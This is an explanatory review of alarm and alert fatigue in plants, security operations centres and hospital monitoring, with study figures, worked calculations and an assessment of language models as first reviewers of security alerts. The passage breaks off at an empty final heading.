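A plant with a low average alarm rate can also have floods. If alarms arrived independently at an average of one every ten minutes, a ten-minute period with ten or more would occur less than once a century. Real plants have floods far more often because one fault sets off many alarms. A plant with 144 alarms a day would meet the daily limit of 150 even if all of them sounded within one hour, or 24 every ten minutes. ISA-18.2 therefore also limits floods to less than 1% of the time, and defines a flood as more than ten alarms to one operator in ten minutes.

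Neither kind of limit measures whether the alarms are worth answering. The West African system raised less than one conflict alert a day, far below any limit in the guides, and nearly all of them were false. A plant could reach its target by removing useful alarms and keeping useless ones, so operators also need to know what share of the remaining alarms require action.

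## How do security analysts cope with mostly false alerts?

Security analysts tell real threats from false alerts mainly by knowing what is normal for the network they watch. Few experiments have tested how well this works when most alerts are false. In the most direct one, people whose alerts were 86% false took about 40% longer than people whose alerts were 50% false, but were about as accurate. Threats may be harder to catch when they make up 1% of cases or less, as they do for many analysts.

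### Inside a security centre

A security operations centre runs hundreds or thousands of detection rules, and their alerts collect in a shared queue. Ndichu and colleagues describe a common division of labour. Tier 1 analysts check each alert first and escalate those that look serious, Tier 2 analysts investigate the escalated alerts, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden threats and reconstruct past attacks.

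*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) covers seven kinds of alert from real centres, including changed passwords, new user accounts, unusual file access, suspicious commands, and logins from two places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in time. Each kind needs its own test. For example, a new account is worth pursuing if it has elevated privileges, and a command matters if an administrator's account ran malicious code. The paper sorts alerts that need no action into four groups: suspicious but expected behaviour, a flawed rule, bad data, and too little evidence to tell.

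Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SHERAGENT* that a proper check of a high-severity alert takes 10 to 20 minutes, based on a study with ten practitioners.

### How many alerts arrive?

Published alert volumes differ more than a thousandfold, partly because researchers count alerts at different stages. Some count every alert a detection tool raises, while others count only those that reach a person after software has removed duplicates and combined related alerts.

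*From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security centres, cites earlier work that found a median of about 100 alerts a day per organisation and nearly 1,000 for the largest. It notes that other reports go well above 10,000. Li and colleagues studied the security centre of an internet company with billions of users and reported two sets of figures, one about ten times the other. The lower set, with thousands of raw alerts a day and hundreds left for people to check, fits better with the hundreds of thousands of raw events they collected in three months.

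The most detailed measurement comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 115.6 million alerts produced by an American supercomputing centre's network monitor between April 2018 and July 2022.

| Source | What it counts | Alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Raw network alerts at one research centre | 24,000–134,000 |
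| Li and colleagues | Raw alerts at one internet company | Thousands |
| Li and colleagues | Alerts left for manual checking there | Hundreds |
| *From Hype to ROI* | Alerts at the median organisation | About 100 |

Reviewing 100 alerts at 10 to 20 minutes each would take two to four analysts a full eight-hour day. If all nine members of the supercomputing centre's security team spent eight hours only reading raw alerts, they would have about 11 seconds for each alert at the lowest daily count and two seconds at the highest. They could not have examined each alert individually, and from 2020 the centre's software blocked some of the suspicious addresses automatically.

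A centre's alert total may also depend heavily on one source. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examines the detection rules of a centre with several client organisations, where a single large educational institution accounted for more than 28 million alerts.

The mix of alerts depends on what the centre protects. Li and colleagues' figures for December 2025 show that 80% of the alerts that needed a person came from cloud servers, 12% from office computers running Windows and 8% from outside clients. The most common attack was hijacking machines to mine cryptocurrency in the cloud, and malicious files on the office computers.

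### What does "99% false positives" mean?

Wei and colleagues cite Alahmadi and colleagues for the best-known figure for false security alerts, false-positive rates "approaching 99%". That estimate comes from an interview with a lead analyst who was describing only his or her own centre. The analyst said of the alerts, "we still have to look at them". Figures from respondents to Alahmadi and colleagues' survey varied widely. One respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in every 200.

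In Yang and colleagues' logs, the share of false alerts depends heavily on what counts as false. The earlier figure of 0.01% for alerts related to a real attack comes from these logs and covers only successful attacks. At least another 27% of alerts came from failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers. If only successful attacks count as real, 99.99% of the alerts were false. If failed attempts also count, the share drops to 73% or less. If an alert is false only when the monitor was wrong about what happened, the share is about 24% at most.

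The centre in *Ruling the Unruly* uses close to the strictest definition of a true positive. It reports an incident to a client only when at least one step of an attack has succeeded, so a correct alert about a failed attack usually does not count. This is reasonable for clients who want to know about damage, but it makes the detection rules look worse than they are.

These definitions may also explain a disagreement among analysts. Alahmadi and colleagues report that staff interviewed in an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues did not consider false positives a significant problem. In Alahmadi's own survey, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. An analyst who considers a benign trigger a correct alert could complain about the volume but not about false positives.

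Yang and colleagues' 0.01% figure can also make attacks seem harder to find than they are, because one attack may set off many alerts. In November 2021, an intruder got into a server through a badly configured database and used it to attack other machines. The attack set off about 1,100 alerts, of which 1,069 were for repeated attempts to log in to outside systems. An analyst needed to notice only one of them. With 11 successful attacks in just over four years, the team could go months without an alert from one and then get hundreds in a day.

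The centre's record is better than the odds suggest. It confirmed 227 successful attacks over 20 years and detected about two-thirds of them on the day they happened. But that record leaves out any attacks that nobody noticed. The network alerts also could not detect four of the 11 recent attacks, so even a team that checked every alert would have needed other evidence to find those four.

### How analysts decide

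Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees began with the tools they trusted, then asked questions such as whether the activity was still going on and which programs were running on the server. They most respected alarms that combined several sources of evidence under rules they had written themselves, and least respected commercial tools with one-sentence descriptions and secret logic. One said he could not respect an alarm if the tool did not show why it had fired.

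Much of the useful knowledge was non-technical. One team investigated a large flow of data from a customer to another company, and eventually found that the customer had just bought that company. Another team was misled by a drop in a customer's network activity on Fridays, when the customer's staff did not work. An analyst who knew these facts could have dismissed both alarms quickly.

Analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks often lack such knowledge. They see only the records the customer agrees to share, and for government work the network diagrams may be classified. An analyst in a small in-house team, by contrast, can ask a colleague. Many analysts at monitoring firms can notify the customer but have no authority to block anything.

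Some decisions involve less thought. In the survey, 47% of practitioners said they processed alerts by severity rating. Ndichu and colleagues warn that analysts under pressure may skim by severity, rely too heavily on a tool's scores or suppress whole classes of alert. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) points out that narrowing a detection rule has a lasting effect, whereas closing an alert affects only that alert.

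The interviews are better evidence of how analysts reason than of how often they are right. They covered 21 people at seven centres, most of them in Britain and in the security industry, and managers helped recruit them. Several interviewees said they had lost trust in certain alarms, but the researchers did not measure whether they missed more attacks as a result.

When an analyst misjudges an alert, the same alert sometimes recurs. In Li and colleagues' sample, about 40% of alerts recurred often, some for more than a week, which suggests that investigators had not found how the attacker got in. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers focused on cases that the company's existing system had handled badly. Missing the point of entry can have serious consequences. Li and colleagues cite Toll Group, an Australian logistics company that did not find it after a ransomware attack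 in early 2020. In a second attack that May, attackers stole 200 gigabytes of data.

### An experiment with 50% and 86% false alerts

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested the effect of changing only the share of false alerts. They recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, mainly through computing mailing lists and security courses. Each volunteer played a junior analyst who decided whether to escalate each alert to a senior analyst.

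Every alert was for "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities within a short time. The participants saw the cities, the time between logins, how many attempts succeeded and failed, the type of internet provider and the likelihood that the user had a virtual private network (VPN). A VPN can make someone appear to be in another country. A playbook listed typical travel times and explained how to weigh the evidence. In one real alert, an account logged in from Seattle and then from Moscow less than two hours later, both times through an ordinary home or office connection. Another alert, for logins from a computer in London and a mobile phone registered in Miami, was false because a phone abroad may still connect through its home country.

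One group saw 25 real and 25 false alerts, and the other saw seven real and 43 false. Nobody told them the proportions or whether their answers were correct. After the researchers excluded one participant who had failed an attention check, the results were:

| | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| Real alerts escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Real alerts escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
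| Escalated alerts that were real, median | 80% | 33% |
| Escalated alerts that were real, mean | 80% | 42% |
| All alerts judged correctly, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Total time, median | 13.4 min | 18.8 min |

The groups did not differ to a statistically significant degree in the share of real alerts they escalated. They did differ reliably in time and in precision, the share of escalated alerts that were real. Precision was 80% in the first group and 33% in the second. The paper's abstract describes the second group's precision as "47% lower", but it was 47 percentage points lower, or 59% lower in relative terms.

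### Did more false alerts make people judge worse?

Layman and Roden conclude that cutting false alerts to 50% would make analysts considerably more accurate. But an analyst's precision, like a monitor's PPV, falls when fewer alerts are real, even if the analyst judges each one the same way.

The first group's results make it possible to estimate the size of this effect. On average, its members escalated 78% of the 25 real alerts, or 19.5. For 80% of all escalations to be real, they must also have escalated about five of the 25 false alerts, or 20%. If the second group had judged alerts in the same way, its precision would have been

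(7 × 0.78) / (7 × 0.78 + 43 × 0.20) ≈ 0.39.

The second group's actual mean was 0.42, so the change in the mix is enough to explain the whole drop in precision without any decline in judgement.

This calculation is approximate because averages of individual scores do not combine exactly. The first group's overall accuracy of 75% implies that it wrongly escalated about 28% of false alerts instead of 20%. The predicted precision is then 0.31, even further below what the second group achieved.

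The lower precision still matters to the senior analysts who receive the escalations. Suppose a junior analyst with the first group's error rates handles 1,000 alerts, of which ten are real. She escalates about eight real alerts and 198 false ones, so only 4% of what reaches her senior colleague is real. For half of her escalations to be real, she would have to escalate fewer than 1% of the false alerts. A centre with mostly false alerts needs junior analysts who are far more selective than the participants in this experiment, or its senior analysts will also receive mostly false alerts.

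The two groups' hit rates on real alerts did not differ significantly, but the estimate of the difference is imprecise. Each member of the second group saw only seven real alerts, so one miss changed that person's score by 14 percentage points. Judging by the spread of the scores, the second group's true hit rate could have been anywhere from about 3 points higher than the first group's to 21 points lower. The second group may also have wrongly escalated a slightly smaller share of false alerts. A lower hit rate and fewer wrong escalations would suggest a stricter criterion for escalating alerts, as in experiments on rare targets, but the evidence here is too weak to establish one. Participants received no feedback, which may have kept any such shift small.

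Some apparent errors may also reflect disagreement about the answer key. Roden and Layman (2020) report in a companion paper on the alerts, *Cry Wolf: Toward an Experimentation Platform*, that two of the most difficult "false" alerts had nearly impossible travel times. A cautious analyst could reasonably have escalated both.

### Why did the second group take longer?

People in the second group spent an average of 21.4 seconds on each alert, compared with 15.6 seconds in the first. The extra time suggests they had not stopped caring, since dismissing distrusted alerts without reading them would have been quicker. The two groups rated their workload and frustration similarly.

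Layman and Roden suggest that people check an unreliable system more carefully, and cite the slower responses in Getty and colleagues' experiment. But participants in that experiment had a second task that rewarded them for delaying. In Layman and Roden's experiment, the alerts were the only task, so participants spent the extra seconds on the alerts.

A second possibility is that false alerts take longer to judge. This would explain the whole difference only if a false alert took about 24 seconds and a real one about 8. Some false alerts did require a careful look at the travel times or at how mobile phones connect, but a threefold gap seems large. The software recorded when each participant opened and judged each alert, so the researchers could test this, and they acknowledge that they still need to.

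The slower group may also have had too few real alerts to learn what one looked like. Layman and Roden describe a supporting experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012). One group trained on alerts of which 52% were real, and the other on alerts of which 12% were real. The first group then caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms. Both groups took the same test, in which 32% of alerts were real, so the mix of alerts in the test cannot explain the difference. A new analyst who sees almost nothing but false alerts in the first months may therefore learn the work more slowly.

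The experiment lasted less than an hour and used one kind of alert, so the 40% slowdown it found may not apply to a working centre. Participants also had no reason to hurry. An analyst whose managers count closed tickets might respond to the same doubts by spending less time on each alert.

### When threats are very rare

*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) found that people missed a larger share of threats when threats were very rare. Participants did simulated office work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed, and accuracy fell more and more steeply as attacks became rarer.

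Layman and Roden think detection may suffer only when nearly all alerts are false, which would reconcile the two experiments. That is possible, but the tasks also differed. The email users had to notice an attack while doing other work, and no monitor had flagged the message, so they were more like an analyst who must spot a problem when no alert sounds. At the 1% rate, each person also received only three attacks. The results agree with the low-prevalence effect in visual search and with the simulated security watch by Sawyer and colleagues, but none of these experiments used a queue made up entirely of alerts.

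Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which people become worse at catching the remaining attacks as automatic filters remove more of them. Better filters can still make an organisation safer. Suppose 60 attacks arrive and people miss 10% of them, so six succeed. If a filter stops 57 of the 60, at most three can succeed, even if people miss them all. The paradox becomes dangerous if managers assume that staff will catch the remaining three as reliably as they would have caught the original 60.

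### The Target breach

In November and December 2013, thieves stole the financial and personal information of as many as 110 million customers of Target, an American retailer, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Target had recently installed a $1.6 million detection system from the security company FireEye, and it detected the attack. *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (Schneier, 2014) quotes a press account in which the system issued its first alerts on 30 November and more on 2 December, before the thieves began sending card data out of the network. Target's investigators went back over the records only after the Justice Department contacted the company in mid-December.

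The committee's staff concluded that Target "failed to respond to multiple automated warnings". They relied on information that was already public (Consumerist, *Senate Report*, 2014), so their conclusion does not independently confirm the press accounts.

Alahmadi and colleagues recount that the monitoring team in Bangalore noticed the alarm during the Target breach and escalated it to the company's centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. Researchers often cite the breach as an example of analysts overwhelmed by noise, but the failure came after the first review. The centre may have received so many false escalations that this one looked like all the others, its staff may have distrusted a system they had used for only a few months, or they may have read the alert and misjudged it. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how many escalations the centre received that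 week and how many of its earlier ones had been real.

False alarms may have contributed in another way. The FireEye system could delete malicious files automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off, so the attack could continue until a person stopped it. Alahmadi and colleagues say security centres commonly switch it off because they expect many false alarms and do not want software to delete a legitimate file and disrupt the business.

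## What helps reviewers respond better?

Hospitals can remove a large share of nuisance alarms by having monitors wait a few seconds longer before they sound, or by choosing alarm limits that suit the patient. In tests on recorded security data, ranking alerts by risk puts most of the real ones near the top of the list. There is much less evidence that such changes help reviewers catch more real problems, because most evaluations count the alarms removed and few count the problems missed. Training has had small or uncertain effects. Language models can investigate security alerts before a person sees them, but they have missed many attacks when used in the usual ways.

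### Limits and delays on hospital monitors

Many low-oxygen alarms would end by themselves within seconds, so a monitor that waits a little before sounding never reports them. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* estimates the effect from 94,575 hours of recordings of 3,430 patients. With different limits and delays, each patient would have had the following number of low-oxygen alarms a day:

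| Delay before sounding | Limit 81% | Limit 85% | Limit 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.9 | 4.8 | 28.8 |
| 30 seconds | 0.7 | 3.7 | 22.8 |
| 40 seconds | 0.6 | 2.7 | 17.5 |

At an oxygen alarm limit of 85%, doubling the delay from 20 to 40 seconds removes 44% of the alarms, but help for a patient whose oxygen is falling fast starts 20 seconds later. Lowering the limit from 89% to 85% at a 30-second delay removes 84% of the alarms, but a patient whose oxygen settles at 86% then never sets one off.

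Intensive care recordings give a similar result. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* found 62% fewer alarms with an 88% limit and a 25-second delay than with a 90% limit and a 15-second delay. Neither analysis can show how many of the avoided alarms would have led a nurse to help a patient.

In the intensive care data, 10% of patients caused more than half of the alarms at any setting. Adjusting the limits for those patients could remove many alarms without affecting the rest. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, describes an American study by Clemenson and Tellson that adjusted heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by 15%. Nonactionable alarms fell by 43%, reportedly without compromising patient safety. But serious missed problems are rare, so only a very large study could rule out a small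 increase in them.

In *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and colleagues report a randomised trial at a children's hospital. Staff on four units discussed the patients with the most alarms at regular safety meetings, while four other units served as controls. Unit-wide alarm rates did not fall, apparently because the meetings covered too few patients, but rates fell for the children whose alarms the staff discussed.

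Hospitals can also remove duplicate alarms. Staff in a transplant and cardiac intensive care unit switched off the alarm for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, because the monitor already had an alarm for any irregular heart rate. They also changed several alarm limits and delays at the same time and retrained the nurses. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* concludes that these steps were not enough to improve alarm fatigue.

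### Did patients do better?

The most encouraging evidence about patients comes from Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire, which added alarms when it began to monitor the oxygen and heart rate of all patients on an orthopaedic unit after surgery. It chose limits that would rarely set off an alarm. According to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2012), the system reacted only when oxygen fell below 80% or the heart rate went below 50 or above 140. Nurses could adjust these limits by up to 10%, and larger changes needed a doctor's order. Health Data Management's *Pulse Oximetry System Slashes Rescue Events* adds that the system paged a nurse only after a reading had stayed beyond the limit for more than 30 seconds. Judging by the table above, such settings would produce fewer than one low-oxygen alarm per patient per day.

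Dartmouth Medical School (2010) reports that after a hospital introduced pulse oximetry surveillance, emergency rescue calls fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient days. The original paper, *Impact of pulse oximetry surveillance on rescue events* (2010), compared 11 months before the change with 10 months after it and collected matching data elsewhere over the same period. When the hospital extended the system, outcomes improved on all the surgical units but not on the medical ones.

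These results suggest that a monitor can be useful even if its alarm seldom sounds. However, the study compared infrequent alarms with the unit's earlier care, not with more sensitive alarms, so a limit of 85% might have worked better or worse than 80%.

A hospital that removes alarms can record how much of the time patients' oxygen stays within the target range, to find out whether it has removed too many without waiting for rescue calls or deaths. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* used this measure for newborns.

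### Ranking security alerts by risk

A security centre can keep all its alerts but change the order in which analysts see them. Under risk-based alerting, a program scores each alert partly by what else has happened on the same machine. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account and a large outgoing transfer may each be harmless, but all three on one computer in a day could mean malware is stealing data.

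Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested five clues on eight sets of recorded alerts:

- the severity level that the rule's author had assigned
- the number of alerts on the same machine within a short time
- the number of different kinds of alert there
- how rare that kind of alert was
- whether the alerts came at irregular intervals, since harmless automated jobs tend to run on a schedule

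The researchers scored each ranking by the chance that it put a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one. A random order scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Ranking by the combined clues averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. For each dataset, the researchers set the weights of the clues using only the other seven, so they did not tune the ranking to the data they tested it on.

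If analysts had time for only the top 10% of alerts in the two datasets with the smallest share of real ones, they would have received:

| Dataset | All alerts | Real alerts | Real alerts in top 10%, by risk | Real alerts in top 10%, by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIT-ADS Suricata | 9,186 | 44 | 43 | 28.6 on average |
| DEDALE Sigma | 1,819 | 51 | 50 | 7.7 on average |

This is a large improvement, and the test counted missed alerts as well as discarded ones. But most of the alerts analysts saw would still be false, because the share of true alerts in the top 10% (the PPV) works out at about 5% in the first dataset and 27% in the second.

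The best ranking also requires a wait, typically about half an hour, because it uses alerts that arrive after the one being scored. With earlier alerts alone, the average score fell to 0.75, barely better than ranking by severity. A centre that must stop an attack within minutes would therefore lose most of the advantage.

Only one of the eight datasets contained ordinary activity from a real company. The others came from test networks with simulated users. Uetz and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that better ranking would reduce alert fatigue, but they did not test that assumption with analysts.

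### Exclusions that stay in place

An analyst tired of a noisy rule can add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising an alert in a particular case. For example, the maintainers of one rule for detecting password theft excluded taskhostw.exe, a standard Windows program that had been causing false alarms. Unlike a low ranking, an exclusion removes the alert altogether.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* follows nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider.

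The paper suggests that this is because people usually review a rule after it raises an alert, and an exclusion prevents that alert. Maintainers also did not appear to take more care when more was at stake. Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the only defence against an attack technique as on rules that had backups, although the first group had only 71 exclusions.

Attackers can exploit some of these gaps. The paper examined exclusions based on a file's name or location and found that a program with no special privileges could match 64% of the values in them. Sometimes an attacker only has to give a file the right name. An exclusion limited to a protected system folder is safer because an attacker must first gain permission to write there.

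An old exclusion may still be needed, since the harmless program may still be running. The study did not count attacks that exclusions had hidden, and it covers the shared rules but not each centre's own exceptions. But a centre that judges its tuning by the fall in alerts will count every exclusion as a success, including one that hides an attack. The paper proposes that maintainers first review broad exclusions that any program could match. An expiry date on each exclusion would also prompt a review, even when no alert does.

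### Graded alarms

A graded alarm, which researchers call a likelihood alarm, has several levels that show how likely a problem is. An on/off alarm sounds the same whether the problem is almost certain or barely possible.

The earlier worked example of a monitor with about 20 real and 1,000 false flags a day illustrates the benefit. Suppose that it labels the most suspicious flags "likely" and the others "possible". Using the higher threshold from that example as the dividing line gives:

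| Level | Real flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| Possible | 2 | 980 | 0.2% |

A busy reviewer can check the 36 "likely" flags first and still find about nine-tenths of the problems. The other two problems stay in the queue as "possible" flags, whereas a higher threshold would have removed them. But if reviewers learn to ignore all "possible" flags, the result is the same as if the monitor had never raised them.

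Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Participants did a tracking task while judging whether a set of numbers came from a "signal" condition. A simulated monitor indicated how likely a signal was, through either colours or synthetic speech. The graded alarms helped participants divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

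Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared graded alarms with on/off ones. Participants trusted the graded alarms more, complied with them more often and did better at both the alarm task and the other task. When participants could check the underlying data, their decisions about alarms improved with both systems. Checking made them worse at the other task when they used the on/off alarm, as it had for the students in the chemical plant, but not when they used the graded one.

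Adding levels to an alert does not always help. Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots did no better with a three-level alert than with a simple one. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025) suggest in *Signal Design Handbook* that air traffic control screens could show the system's confidence that a hazard will occur, but they do not report a trial of this.

### Supporting data beside the flag

A reviewer can often judge a flag faster if the relevant evidence is already on the screen. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that suggests which data an analyst should look at for a particular alert, such as packet counts or traffic contents. The program shows evidence for and against each type of attack but does not recommend an answer.

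Thirteen people who were not security analysts classified alerts with and without the program. When the program gave them all its suggestions at the start, their accuracy improved by 21% and they took 24% less time. Results were mixed when they exchanged suggestions with the program over several rounds.

Experienced analysts might gain less, because they already know where to look. The program had also learned from simulated analysts, so the experiment did not test whether it could learn the habits of real ones. Even so, the program improved both speed and accuracy, while most of the other remedies improve one but worsen the other.

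### Organising the work

Managers can also change who reviews flags and when. Much of the case for doing so comes from laboratory experiments on switching, interruption and vigilance, which did not test these policies in a working hospital or security centre. They are therefore reasonable recommendations more than proven remedies:

| Policy | Reason to expect a benefit | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
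| Group flags by type | Switching slows people down, though the estimated saving for a queue of 120 flags ranged from seconds to over half an hour | Urgent flags in the last group wait longer |
| Protect time for review | Interruptions of a few seconds doubled or tripled errors of sequence | Someone else must answer urgent alarms |
| Rotate reviewers | Detection fell after 30 minutes in the simulated security watch | The next person may not know the case |
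| Appoint a dedicated watcher | Other staff are interrupted only by alarms that the watcher passes on | The watcher may tire and cannot examine the patient |
| Use specialists | They learn what is normal for one kind of flag | Each has a separate queue, so one may be idle while another is overloaded |

Some field evidence suggests that more staffing helps, since the Philadelphia nurses responded much faster when they had only one patient. But the nurses in that study were not assigned to patients at random, and few hospitals could afford one nurse for every patient on an ordinary ward.

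A little queueing theory helps explain why reviewers need spare time. Suppose that an average of five alerts an hour arrive at random, and that each takes an average of ten minutes to review, though some take far longer than others. One reviewer could handle six an hour, so she appears to have enough time. If λ is the number of alerts that arrive per hour and μ the number she can review, the average wait before she starts on an alert is

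λ / (μ × (μ − λ)) = 5 / (6 × 1) hours,

or 50 minutes. Alerts tend to pile up whenever several arrive together, and she has only one hour in six to catch up.

A second reviewer makes an enormous difference, and the wait also depends on how the two divide the work:

| Arrangement | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 50 minutes |
| Two specialists, each with half of the alerts | 7 minutes |
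| Two generalists who share one queue | 2 minutes |

Alerts wait longer with specialists because neither specialist can help when the other is busy. Specialists are still the better choice if their knowledge makes them fast enough. In this example, they would finish alerts as soon as the generalists did, on average, if each alert took them eight minutes instead of ten. They might also make fewer mistakes, which the calculation doesn't include.

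### Training and reminders

Training raised effective responses to alarms from 38.9% to 46.9% in a frequently cited study of 60 nurses in an intensive care unit in southern Iran (Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues, 2021, *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*). The nurses attended six four-hour sessions on topics such as how to prepare the skin for electrodes, when to replace them and how to adjust alarm limits. Observers recorded alarms for 100 hours before the training and 100 hours after it.

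| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 694 | 522 |
| False alarms | 552 | 255 |
| True alarms, including technical ones | 142 | 267 |
| Effective responses | 270 | 245 |
| Effective responses as a share of alarms | 38.9% | 46.9% |

The number of effective responses fell, and the percentage rose only because the number of alarms fell faster. The mix of true and false alarms also changed. If nurses had responded effectively to about 34% of false alarms and 60% of true ones both before and after the training, the totals would be almost the same as those observed. The training may have improved the alarms without changing how nurses reacted to them.

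That would still be worthwhile, since better electrodes and settings could explain much of the drop in false alarms. But the training can't easily explain why true alarms nearly doubled, and the patients may have been sicker in the second period. The study had no comparison unit. The published tables are also inconsistent, with one listing 33 breathing-rate alarms after the training and another listing 69.

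In *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of training nurses at an Israeli hospital and letting them set alarm limits, which doctors had previously controlled. The share of relevant monitor alarms that drew any visible reaction, even a raised head, rose from 65% to 69% in the children's intensive care unit and stayed at 50% in the adult unit. Yet 90% of the nurses in the children's unit and 75% in the adult unit said they felt more confident about setting limits. This suggests that asking staff whether training has helped is a poor substitute for watching how they respond.

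A reminder card had more promising results. For *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026) put a laminated checklist under each monitor in one Istanbul intensive care unit for 15 days. Average response times fell from 43 to 35 seconds for low-priority alarms, from 36 to 30 for medium-priority ones and from 13 to 10 for critical ones. Nurses also reported less alarm fatigue.

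The three comparison units had no critical alarms to compare. For medium-priority alarms, their average response time was 56.5 seconds both before and after, with the same spread, and the average number of repeated alarms also matched to two decimal places. Two separate days of observation would be very unlikely to agree so closely, so the comparison adds little. Nurses may also have responded faster because the card was new and they knew researchers were watching.

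### Feedback and test items

Reviewers need feedback to learn which monitors to trust, but when real problems are rare, feedback can also make them less willing to call something a problem, as it did in the experiment with coloured dots. An analyst who hears that her last 50 alerts were all false may want more evidence before she accepts the next one as real.

One solution is to show people more real problems. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, tried several ways to stop people from becoming too reluctant to report targets when targets were rare. Most failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked. People then stayed more willing to report targets through later periods in which targets were rare and they received no feedback.

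Airport security uses a related method called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and then tells the screener whether she caught it. This makes threats seem more common and keeps screeners familiar with what they look like. Wolfe and colleagues' result supports the method only indirectly, because their participants practised in separate bursts rather than on occasional test items mixed in with real ones.

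Test items also help a security centre estimate what share of real attacks its analysts catch. This is otherwise very hard to measure, because the centre can't count attacks that analysts wrongly closed and nobody discovered later. Suppose it adds 30 known attacks to a queue of 1,000 alerts, 20 of which are real attacks. If an analyst catches 27 of the 30, her estimated hit rate is 90%, with a plausible range of about 73% to 98%. Adding the test items also raises the share of alerts that deserve escalation from 2% to nearly 5%.

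Fake alerts planted as tests must resemble real problems, or analysts will learn to recognise the tests instead of the problems. Such tests also suit a review queue much better than a bedside alarm, because an analyst loses a few minutes on a fake attack, whereas a nurse who runs to a fake cardiac arrest may leave a patient who needs her.

### Language models as first reviewers

A language model can search the logs around an alert and then either close it or pass it to an analyst. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tested a model that chose from a set of prepared searches, summarised the results and gave a verdict. Its verdicts were significantly more accurate than the same model's without this procedure. But the test used only two half-hour periods of activity, one with an attack and one without, and a single invented alert that warned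 of "Suspicious behaviour". Repeated runs can show how consistent the model is on those two cases, but not how well it would handle others.

In a much larger test, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, 2026) gave GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, 225 of them related to an attack. They compared five common ways of organising the model's work, such as having it search step by step, vote among several attempts or review its own answer. Even the best of these missed 40% of the attack alerts.

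Two of the failures are especially relevant to anyone who supervises such a system:

- **Empty searches.** The model often treated a search that found nothing as evidence that nothing was wrong. When it worked step by step, it dismissed 99% of attack alerts if none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30% if at least one did.
- **Self-review.** When the model reviewed its own decisions, it corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones.

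Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA that divides the work among four copies of the model. One plans the investigation and proposes a verdict, another runs the searches, a third argues against the verdict, and a fourth decides. The fourth needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. This reduced the share of attack alerts missed to 3%.

The test was easier than that figure suggests, though. Two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A program that simply escalated every alert from those two rules would have done slightly better than AIDA:

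| Method | Attack alerts missed | Share of all alerts sent to analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Five common approaches | 40–70% | 8.5–14.0% |
| AIDA | 3.1% | 18.4% |
| Escalate everything from two rules | 2.2% | 17.6% |

The simple program would do badly on a network where harmless activity also triggered those rules. But the comparison means the test cannot show how well AIDA handles alerts that are hard to tell apart.

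Attacks were also far more common in the sample than in most queues. AIDA wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%, so about 95% of the alerts it sent to analysts were real. If only ten of 10,000 alerts were real and the error rates stayed the same, it would escalate about ten real alerts and 117 false ones. Analysts would review about 127 alerts instead of 10,000, but more than 90% of those would still be false.

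### The queue that remains

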